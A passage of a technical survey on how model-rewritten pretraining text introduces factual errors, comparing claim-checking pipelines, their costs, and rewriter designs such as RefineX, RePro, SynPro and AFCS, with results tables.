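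An unreliable judge can still be useful for training, because rewards only have to be right more often than not across many attempts. A filter's mistake about the only page on a bridge, by contrast, can't be offset by other verdicts. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts, made with references, to reward a 1.4-billion-parameter model for accurate continuations. The model then averaged 57.6 on several factuality tests, compared with 44.0 after ordinary training on the same corpus. GPT-OSS-120B also graded most of those tests, so the model may partly have learned to write what that judge rates highly. But accuracy also rose from 21.5 to 27.7 percent on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge.

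### Searching for evidence

Evidence from outside the document gets around the limits of memory. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several systems for checking long texts, and they share the same basic steps:

1. Split the text into single claims, such as "The bridge opened in 1935."
2. Rewrite claims that depend on context, so that "It closed two years later" names the bridge and the year.
3. Search the web or a fixed collection for passages about each claim.
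4. Have a model decide whether the passages support the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole text.

Not all of the systems include the second step, and some skip searches to save money. *EAVer* (2026) describes a model that groups claims about the same person or thing and searches only if it has medium or low confidence in at least one claim in the group. Its training examples cover 19,334 claims in 1,447 texts, or about 13 per text, with far fewer searches than claims. But if the model is confident that the bridge opened in 1935, it can approve the claim without looking for evidence, even if the date is wrong.

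Accuracy depends on the kind of claim and on how much searching and reading the system does. *DeepFact* (2026) tested how well checkers could label claims as supported or unsupported. The claims came from long research reports written by AI agents. The paper's own system, which can search repeatedly and read whole documents, was right 83.4 percent of the time. The best earlier agent reached 69.1 percent, and the best system based on short search results reached 58.5 percent, not far above guessing. However, letting the earlier agent search more deeply lowered its accuracy slightly and raised its cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim.

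The systems based on short search results often labelled a claim as unsupported when the search failed. A filter built on such a system would reject true statements about obscure subjects because little has been written about them.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated failures of searching from failures of judgement. They had a 9-billion-parameter model check 293 claims, some adapted from Wikipedia and others from real public debate. In one condition, the model searched small collections of passages that human annotators had chosen as evidence. In the other, it searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for each real-world claim, a complete archive of web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points with the full collections, and none of the more elaborate search strategies recovered the loss.

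Even with the small collections, the model was right about only 65.0 percent of the real-world claims. Across the whole set, it wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and in 33 of those cases it had the complete evidence. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them, and the model correctly rejected the claim in its written reasoning but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A program found no passage supporting the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Automatic safeguards like this one had overturned a definite verdict in 18 of the 33 cases.

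Rewritten web pages pose a further problem that these tests don't cover. A search for the bridge's opening date may return the page that the rewriter started from, or another site that copied it, making the misprint look correct. A developer would need to exclude the source and its copies from the evidence, which could leave nothing to check a provincial bridge's date against.

### What it would cost to check a trillion tokens

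*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) gives an unusually clear price for the judging step. The researchers checked 27,751 medical claims against retrieved passages using an OpenAI model at its low reasoning setting, and paid $149.82, or about 0.54 cents per claim. A rough estimate for a trillion tokens of rewritten text can start from that price:

- A typical document has about 830 tokens, the average in the corpus of 582 million documents that Yang and colleagues assembled. A trillion tokens is then about 1.2 billion documents.
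- A third of the documents contain nothing to check, as Yang and colleagues' judge found for real web pages. That leaves 800 million.
- Each remaining document contains 40 claims. This is slightly less dense than the biographies in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), where models made 47 to 78 claims in at most 1,000 tokens.

The result is 32 billion claims, and the number of claims per document affects the cost as much as the price per claim does.

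| Claims per document | Price per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.0054 | $43 million |
| 40 | $0.0054 | $173 million |
| 40 | $0.18, the cheaper agent in *DeepFact* | $5.8 billion |

The first two rows leave out the cost of extracting the claims and searching for evidence. Rewriting is far cheaper than checking. At the speed that Yu and Xiong report for RePro, rewriting a trillion tokens would take about 21,000 hours on an H100 chip, or $64,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. With ReWire's much larger rewriter, the same job would cost about $2.6 million. The middle estimate for checking is more than 60 times that.

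An open model would cost less but not change the conclusion. In the same medical study, Google's 27-billion-parameter MedGemma took 55 hours to judge the claims against evidence from four search methods, or about 2,000 judgements an hour. If it ran on one chip at the same $3 an hour, judging 32 billion claims would still cost about $48 million.

Developers can save money by sending only difficult claims to an expensive judge. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) calls exhaustive checking against full documents "cost-prohibitive". It instead retrieves the five most relevant chunks for each claim and runs a small entailment model first. If that model is more than 99 percent confident that a chunk supports the claim, the check ends. Otherwise, a larger model checks the claim. *DeepFact* found that checking related claims together also reduced the cost considerably, with a minor loss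 of accuracy.

For rewritten text, the search could also be limited to claims that the source doesn't support, which a fidelity check would identify first. If these made up 4 percent of all claims, there would be about 1.3 billion of them, and checking them would cost roughly $7 million. This would catch false additions and let true ones through, but it would miss every error that the rewriter copied from the source.

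Checking a random sample of 10,000 documents would cost even less, about $1,400 under the same assumptions. It would remove almost no errors from the corpus, but it would let the developer estimate how many there are.

### Filtering by what the model already believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* suggests that outside evidence might not be the best filter. The researchers used fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, to try to reduce false statements in long answers from three 7-billion-parameter models. They trained each model either on Wikipedia text or on its own answers, after splitting the text into claims and removing some.

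Researchers compared two filters. The external filter used MiniCheck to keep claims that a Wikipedia article supported. The internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The researchers treated the probe's prediction as what the model believed. A third version of each training text kept claims at random, and all versions of a text had the same number of claims.

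The table shows the percentage of correct claims when the models then wrote biographies of people who were not in the training set.

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9 | 42.6 | – |
| Model's own answers, random claims | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's own answers, external filter | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
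| Model's own answers, internal filter | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

The internal filter gave the best results even though it let through more false claims than the external one. It also did best on plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, though its lead was only 0.1 points for Llama 2's plot summaries. The researchers think that training a model on true facts it hasn't already learned encourages it to make confident claims about things it hasn't learned, while training on claims it already treats as true encourages it to stay within what it has learned. The gains were generally largest for the people and subjects that appear least often in web text, which fits that explanation.

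Shorter answers account for some of the improvement, since keeping claims at random also helped. Before fine-tuning, Mistral made about 63 claims per biography, roughly 19 of them correct. After fine-tuning with the internal filter, it refused to answer 29 percent of the time and otherwise made 10 or 11 claims, about eight of them correct.

That may be a good tradeoff for a chatbot, but it is a poor one for pretraining, where the model is supposed to learn facts it doesn't already know. The clearest example is the missing entry in the table, where Llama 2's internal filter rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, leaving nothing to train on. A filter like that would remove rare facts from a pretraining corpus and keep what the model could already recite. Repeating the process could make this worse, because in Yi and colleagues' analysis, a model that retrains on filtered output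 ends up matching what the filter treats as true.

The researchers note that the method depends on the model's prior knowledge of the subject. A model pretrained from scratch starts with none, so a developer would have to rely on what an older model has learned, including its mistakes.

### Text that is neither true nor false

All these methods assume that a document makes checkable claims. Yang and colleagues' judge put about a third of both real and synthetic documents in a separate class for text with nothing to check. One synthetic example is a memoir of an aunt called Tante Leni, who jumps down from an upper floor at the bank where she works and gulps champagne from a parcel. The aunt is invented, so the memoir doesn't misrepresent a real person, and no search could refute it.

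The judge's instructions put opinions and diaries in the same class as documents about "personal, unknown, or unverifiable entities". A page about a little-known bridge could fall into this class even though the bridge's opening date is a matter of fact. Discarding the whole class would remove a third of the corpus, including most fiction, argument and personal writing, but keeping it would let through false statements about anything too obscure for the judge to recognise.

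If a filter can label passages as possible hallucinations, the developer still has to decide what to do with them. With the tolerant prompt in Tan and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o labeled 2 percent of the original passages definite hallucinations and another 30 percent possible ones.

Disputed claims are also hard to classify. AVeriTeC, the collection of real-world claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used, has separate labels for claims with too little evidence and claims with conflicting evidence. According to their paper, no system in a recent AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either label. A filter that can't detect a dispute will tend to treat one side as true and the other as false. If it favours the same side on every page, it will remove the other side from the corpus.

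A single label for a whole document is a problem even when its claims can be checked. For *DeepStress* (2026), human annotators judged whether documents written by a language model were factual. They nearly always recognised the false ones but also tended to reject documents that were supposed to be correct. *DeepStress* suggests that some documents were only partly right. Neither label fits a page with 39 true claims and one false one. A filter that checks each claim separately could delete only the false sentence, but the sentences around it might still refer to what it said.

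### Code and formal proofs

Code and formal mathematics are different because a computer can test some statements directly. If a rewriter turns a page into a programming tutorial, the developer can run the code, which would immediately expose a nonexistent software package like those Ravichander and colleagues found in models' answers. A calculator could have caught the wrong equations in SmolLM2's mathematical problems. These tests don't use a judge model, so an error can't pass because the judge makes the same mistake as the rewriter.

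Running a program tests only the cases someone tries. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year gives the right answer for 2000, 2023 and 2024 and the wrong one for 1900. If a model writes both the function and its tests, it may make the same mistake in each. Running the program also doesn't test the prose around it. A comment that dates the Gregorian calendar to 1592 instead of 1582 has no effect on the output. A failed run doesn't prove that the code is wrong either, because old tutorials often depend on software that has since changed.

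A proof checker can show that a theorem holds in all cases, not just in the ones that somebody tested. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks the proof. But the proof covers only the theorem as written in Lean, and a rewriter can translate a sentence into the wrong theorem. If the translation accidentally assumes that a number is both even and odd, the program will accept a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction. Somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the English one, which is another fidelity check.

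Most web pages contain nothing that a program can run or prove, and even exercises mix statements a program can check with statements it can't. If a word problem has 300 cars crossing a bridge at £2 each, a program can confirm that the tolls come to £600, but not whether the bridge ever charged a toll.

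## Can the rewriter be built so that there is less to check?

Developers can also reduce errors by limiting what the rewriter can write. The strictest limit lets it delete text but never add any, so it can't invent a Glasgow builder for the bridge. A short program can prove that it hasn't, without a judge model, by confirming that every character of the result appears in the source in the same order.

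### Editing by deletion

ProX, a method from 2024, has a small model write short editing programs instead of new text. Its developers had Llama-3-70B write programs for a sample of web pages, then trained a model with 0.3 billion parameters to write similar ones for the rest. A typical command removes a range of lines, and ordinary software carries it out. ProX can also tidy up strings of text, so it isn't purely a deletion method. In *REFINEX*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found between 0.01 and 0.32 new words per 1,000 tokens of ProX's output, with the most on the lowest-quality pages.

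Bi and colleagues think the weak point of ProX is its training examples. The large model has to identify what to fix and write the fix as correct code at the same time, and it often gets the code wrong. Their method, RefineX, separates the two tasks. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model writes a cleaned copy of the whole page, and software then identifies the changes.

The prompt permits only deletions, but the large model added between 5.5 and 19.3 new words per 1,000 tokens anyway. In one example, students who "didn't really understand" a topic became students who "struggled to grasp" it, though someone who struggles may understand in the end. RefineX throws such changes away. Take this two-line page:

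1. Home | Tickets | Contact
2. The bridge opened in 1932. Click here to book! It cost about £4 million.

Suppose the large model returns "The bridge opened in 1932. It cost around £4 million." The software looks for the smallest set of insertions, replacements and deletions that turns the page into this version, and keeps only the deletions.

| Difference | Type | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 is gone | Deletion | remove_lines(1, 1) |
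| "Click here to book!" is gone | Deletion | remove_str(2, "Click here to book! ") |
| "about" is now "around" | Replacement | None |

Running the two commands on the original page gives "The bridge opened in 1932. It cost about £4 million." The synonym is gone, and if the large model had changed 1932 to 1935, the output would still have the original year.

Bi and colleagues processed about 5 million pages like this. They discarded any page with an insertion or replacement of 20 characters or more, and any page with fewer than 10 characters deleted in total. They used the remaining 2 million to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters to write the programs for new pages. Versions with up to 8 billion parameters did only slightly better. Most programs are 3 to 7 percent of the length of the page, so they take little computing time to generate.

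The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks for 750-million-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens each.

| Editing | Raw pages | Pages first filtered by a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 42.0 |
| ProX | 42.4 | 43.5 |
| RefineX | 42.9 | 44.7 |

The largest gain that Bi and colleagues report, 7.2 percent, is for pages that were both filtered and edited, compared with raw pages. RefineX on its own added 1.3 points. Its half-point lead over ProX on raw pages could be chance, but it also scored higher in the other 11 comparisons, which covered two model sizes and six ways of selecting pages. These gains are in general ability. On raw pages, the MMLU score was 27.5 with and without RefineX.

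Deletion doesn't serve the main purpose of rewriting, which is to get more text out of scarce pages. RefineX deleted 68 percent of the lowest-rated pages entirely, and 20 percent of those one grade higher. Bi and colleagues made up for the loss by processing more raw pages until they had 20 billion tokens, but a developer who had run out of pages couldn't do that. When Yu and Xiong compared methods on a fixed pool of 72 billion tokens, ProX's improvement over the original pages was only about a quarter to a third of RePro's.

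### What deletion can still break

Removing one word can reverse a claim, as when "not" is cut from "The bridge did not close in 1940", or make it too precise, as when "about" is cut from "about £4 million". RefineX can also cut inside a word or number, so it could turn "unsafe" into "safe" or "£14 million" into "£4 million". All of these cuts pass the test that every character comes from the source in the same order. Bi and colleagues measured 0.00 new words per 1,000 tokens, so cuts that create new words must be rare, but a count of new words can't detect a missing "not".

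Two of the edits that Bi and colleagues present as successes remove useful facts. One page, dated 24 June 2016, reviews an album by the band Stage Kids that "comes out this weekend". RefineX deleted the date and the sentence about the release, both of which ProX kept. The RefineX version has only indirect clues to the year, such as a mention that two members have joined since 2011. On a page about the film *Shrek 2*, RefineX deleted the title and the year but kept the plot summary, so a model trained on the edited page could learn from it that Shrek visits his in-laws but not which film this happens in.

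These omissions leave the remaining text true. Losing a "not" is worse, and the rules for choosing training examples don't fully guard against it. They exclude a page if the large model deleted only the word "not", but they don't exclude it if the model also deleted a long advertisement.

The programs do make such errors easier to find, because each one lists its cuts. A developer could hold back any command that removes a number, a negation or a qualifier from a sentence but keeps the rest. Cutting a whole line is usually safer, unless the line is a heading such as "Common myths".

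### Rewarding a rewriter for staying close to its source

A paraphrase needs new words, so a deletion rule can't produce one. RePro instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the ones that scored well. Yu and Xiong score each rewrite as follows:

reward = 3 × quality gain + similarity + structure + length

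- Quality gain is the rewrite's DataMan rating minus the source's, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- Similarity is 1 if the BERTScore between the two texts is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise.
- Structure is 1 if a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model finds that the rewrite keeps the source's formatting, such as its lists and paragraphs. The prompt tells this model to ignore meaning. One of its examples accepts a record in which the name "Alice" has become "A."
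- Length is 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the source. There is no minimum length.

For each page, the rewriter produces eight versions. Training compares each version with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the rewriter more likely to produce versions with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one. A small penalty keeps the rewriter from moving too far from the model it started as. The next table uses invented scores for five versions of a page about the bridge.

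| Version | Quality gain | Similarity | Structure | Length | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Same paraphrase, with 1935 for 1932 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Paraphrase with an invented reason for the bridge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Long essay on bridges | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Near-copy of the page | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1.6 |

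The wrong year has no effect on the reward. Training would encourage only the version with the invented reason, assuming the extra explanation raises its quality rating. RePro's unsupported "initial advances" at Gallipoli are this kind of addition. The essay fails all three faithfulness tests and still gets the same reward as the accurate paraphrase, because one point of quality adds as much as passing all three tests.

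The reward in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, the paper on SynPro, differs in several ways:

reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence

Quality is the rewrite's own DataMan rating. For paraphrases, faithfulness is similarity × structure × length, with the same thresholds as in RePro. Because these terms are multiplied, a rewrite that fails any one test loses the whole faithfulness reward. That loss is equivalent to a full point of quality, whereas the penalty for failing one test in RePro is only a third of a point. For questions and answers, faithfulness is 1 if a judge model finds that the source supports them and 0 if not. This is the only term in either formula that tests whether particular statements are supported.

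Influence estimates how much a rewrite would help the model that the developers are training. Let *g*ₓ be the gradient for the rewrite, which describes how the model's prediction error on it changes with the model's parameters, and *g*ᵣ the gradient for a reference set of useful tasks. A small training step of size *η* on the rewrite changes the error on the reference set by about −*η* *g*ₓ·*g*ᵣ. A step on the reference set changes the error on the rewrite by the same amount. The researchers can therefore train once on the reference set and measure how far the error on each rewrite falls:

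influence = error on the rewrite before that step − error after it

This term doesn't test whether the rewrite is accurate, and its correlation with similarity to the source was close to zero (−0.09). It also raised the share of the rewriter's questions that were about specific facts, from 45.3 to 54.1 percent over successive rounds. That may help the new model learn facts, but it also makes more of the text depend on correct names and dates.

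### What happens without the faithfulness rewards

SynPro's paraphrases had an average BERTScore of 0.68 before the rewriter had any special training and 0.75 after training with all the rewards. Training without the faithfulness reward lowered the average to 0.52, so the rewriter strayed further from its sources than before. RePro's average fell to 0.56 without the similarity reward. With quality as its only reward, RePro quickly reached a high quality score but drifted from its sources.

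This is probably because DataMan rates the rewrite without its source. Its criteria include novelty and creativity, and a rewriter can score higher on both by adding material. SynPro's questions and answers, by contrast, became more faithful even without the reward.

Even with all the rewards, small errors remain. SynPro's page of advice for nervous students, whose rewrite told them to skip difficult problems, also suggests imagining anxiety as a monster and telling it "you need to leave for a while". The rewrite changes this to "you need to take a break beforehand", which turns an order to the monster into advice about resting. The passage still has its numbered tips, most of its vocabulary and about the same length.

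Basing the reward on checks of individual claims would catch more of these errors and cost far less than checking a whole corpus. RePro trained for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 24. If each step used 24 pages with eight rewrites each, the rewards covered about 384,000 rewrites. At 40 claims per rewrite and 0.54 cents per claim, checking every claim would cost about $83,000, compared with the earlier estimate of $173 million for a trillion tokens. The rewriter could still learn to make errors that the judge misses, so developers would need a different judge, or people, to measure the result.

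### Choosing the facts before writing

Similarity rewards give the rewriter little reason to keep a minor date or the last row of a table. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, describe a method from the Chinese company Tencent that selects the facts first and then has a model write text around each one. It works in three steps:

1. A model extracts single facts from a page, using separate prompts for prose, lists, tables and numbers. Each record contains a subject, a relation, a value and the supporting text, such as "bridge – opened in – 1932".
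2. The model checks each record against the source and discards those without support.
3. The model uses the remaining records to write summaries, paraphrases, continuations, and questions with answers. For the questions, the answer is fixed in advance. The model receives "1932" and has to write a question such as "What year did the bridge open?"

Wang and colleagues extracted 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. They used a judge model to measure how many of a sample of source facts appeared in the resulting text. Their method, AFCS, covered 85.1 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for WRAP's prompts and 77.0 percent for Nemotron-CC's. The gap was widest for articles with at least 100 facts, where AFCS covered 82.5 percent and WRAP 61.2 percent. Wang and colleagues also read 200 of the facts that ordinary rewriting had missed. Most concerned minor people and places,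 single rows of lists and tables, or dates that had lost their day or month.

They then trained two existing models on another 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Extra training text | SimpleQA, 7B model | PopQA, 7B model | SimpleQA, 32B model | PopQA, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.63 | 23.06 | 5.94 | 29.17 |
| Original articles | 3.90 | 25.23 | 6.97 | 31.96 |
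| WRAP | 3.99 | 25.74 | 7.10 | 32.46 |
| Nemotron-CC | 3.99 | 26.42 | 6.82 | 33.01 |
| AFCS | 5.63 | 29.80 | 9.11 | 37.22 |

AFCS clearly did best, while WRAP and Nemotron-CC were hardly better than the original articles on SimpleQA. The largest gains were on less popular subjects. For subjects with 100 to 1,000 page views a month, the smaller model answered 20.6 percent of questions correctly with AFCS and 14.7 percent with either of the other rewriting methods. For subjects with more than 10,000 views, it scored 49.9 percent, slightly below the 50.6 percent it had scored before the extra training.

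These results are good evidence that keeping more facts helps a model learn obscure ones, but weaker evidence about accuracy. In a check of 500 articles, 94.1 percent of the extracted facts were correct and verifiable. If the same rate holds for the whole collection, about 18 million records are wrong or unverifiable, and AFCS may write several texts around each one that passes the check. The same Qwen model extracts the facts, checks them and writes the text, so its check may miss its own mistakes.

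Removing the check lowered the smaller model's SimpleQA score by 0.14 points, less than half the standard error. The check may do little, or the benchmark may be too coarse to detect its effect.

The model can still add things around the chosen fact. Questions with fixed answers make up only 12 percent of the AFCS tokens. The rest is freer prose, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may contain unsupported phrasing. They tested the method only on English Wikipedia, where editors have already arranged many facts in tables and lists. Facts would be harder to extract from a messy sales page.

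### Keeping the source pages in the training mix

Developers can leave the rewriter unchanged and also train on the source pages, so that each correct fact in them appears at least once. Suppose a page gives the right date and a developer makes four rewrites of it, each with an independent 10 percent chance of getting the date wrong. The correct date will be in the majority of rewrites for 94.8 percent of such pages. Including the source raises that to 99.6 percent, because it breaks two-to-two ties.

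The calculation changes if the errors aren't independent. A rewriter that has learned the wrong date may repeat it in all four versions, and the false date then outnumbers the true one four to one. Keeping the source helps most with scattered errors, which models are also least likely to learn.

It matters which sources the developer keeps in the training set. SynPro keeps them all. RePro's training set is half original pages and half rewrites, but Yu and Xiong select the best of each separately. A rewrite of a poor page can therefore enter the training set without the page itself, as with ReWire.

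Putting the poor pages back can lower a model's scores. When Yu and Xiong doubled the amount of original text by adding pages with lower ratings, their 1.4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 0.2858 to 0.2711. Deletion could help by removing the advertising from a page before it is added to the training data alongside its rewrite. Yu and Xiong regard editing and paraphrasing as complementary and suggest that future work use both.

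### How the approaches compare

None of these approaches is designed to correct errors in the source, so the table omits such errors. The last column compares each approach with unrestricted rewriting.

| Approach | Errors prevented | Errors left | Cost | Benefit given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only (RefineX) | Added words, replaced names and numbers | Lost negations, qualifiers, dates and titles | 12,480 GPU hours to prepare examples, then very short outputs from a small model | Clearer wording, new formats and additional text |
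| Rewarded paraphrasing (RePro) | Large changes in content, format and length | Altered details and small additions | 1,728 GPU hours for 72 billion tokens, including training | Longer explanations and background |
| Rewarded questions and answers (SynPro) | Most unsupported answers | Omissions and errors the judge misses | A trained judge and repeated training of the rewriter | True answers that go beyond the page |
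| Choosing facts first (AFCS) | Many omissions, especially from lists and tables | Extraction errors and additions around the chosen fact | Extraction, checking and writing with a 30-billion-parameter model | A simple process that works on any page |
| Keeping the source | None in the rewrite, but true versions more often outnumber false ones | Errors repeated across rewrites | Training time spent on original pages | The option of leaving poor pages out |

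Deletion is the only approach that completely rules out a type of error. The others make errors less frequent or less influential, so developers still need to check a sample of the rewrites. AFCS is built to keep facts, while deletion is built to avoid adding them.

### The case for freer rewriting

The restrictions are less useful if the additions they prevent are mostly true. A 70-billion-parameter rewriter has learned far more than a typical web page contains, and a smaller model can learn some of that extra knowledge from the rewrites. ReWire's small lead over RePro on world knowledge fits this argument. So does the performance of the SYNTH models, which recalled facts well for their size after training on text written by language models.

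One of SynPro's ablations suggests the same thing. It used a Nemotron-CC prompt with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter that had no faithfulness training. A model trained on the resulting rewrites averaged 59.8 percent on three school science tests, the same as with the full SynPro system and well above the 53.9 percent from repeating the original pages. Its average across all nine tests was lower than with the full system, at 48.7 percent compared with 50.3, but any false answers in the rewrites did not visibly lower its science scores.

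A rewriter's additions are most likely to be right on subjects like school science, because thousands of pages explain photosynthesis and even a small model has learned the basics. When a rewriter adds the builder's name to a page about a provincial bridge, it is probably guessing, and the new model's training data may contain no other page that corrects the guess. The AFCS results support treating the two cases differently, since closer attention to the source made no difference on the most popular subjects but helped a great deal on obscure ones.

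A developer could therefore allow additions on well-covered subjects and apply strict rules to pages about obscure ones. In practice, developers often give the rewriter more freedom on low-quality pages instead, as Su and colleagues did with their permissive prompt. Page quality is a poor basis for this choice, because a badly written page may be the only source on its subject.

The rewriter could also put its additions in a separate paragraph after the paraphrase. The developer would then need to check only the paraphrase for fidelity to the source and only the additions for truth. If the additions proved unreliable, the developer could delete them and keep the paraphrase.
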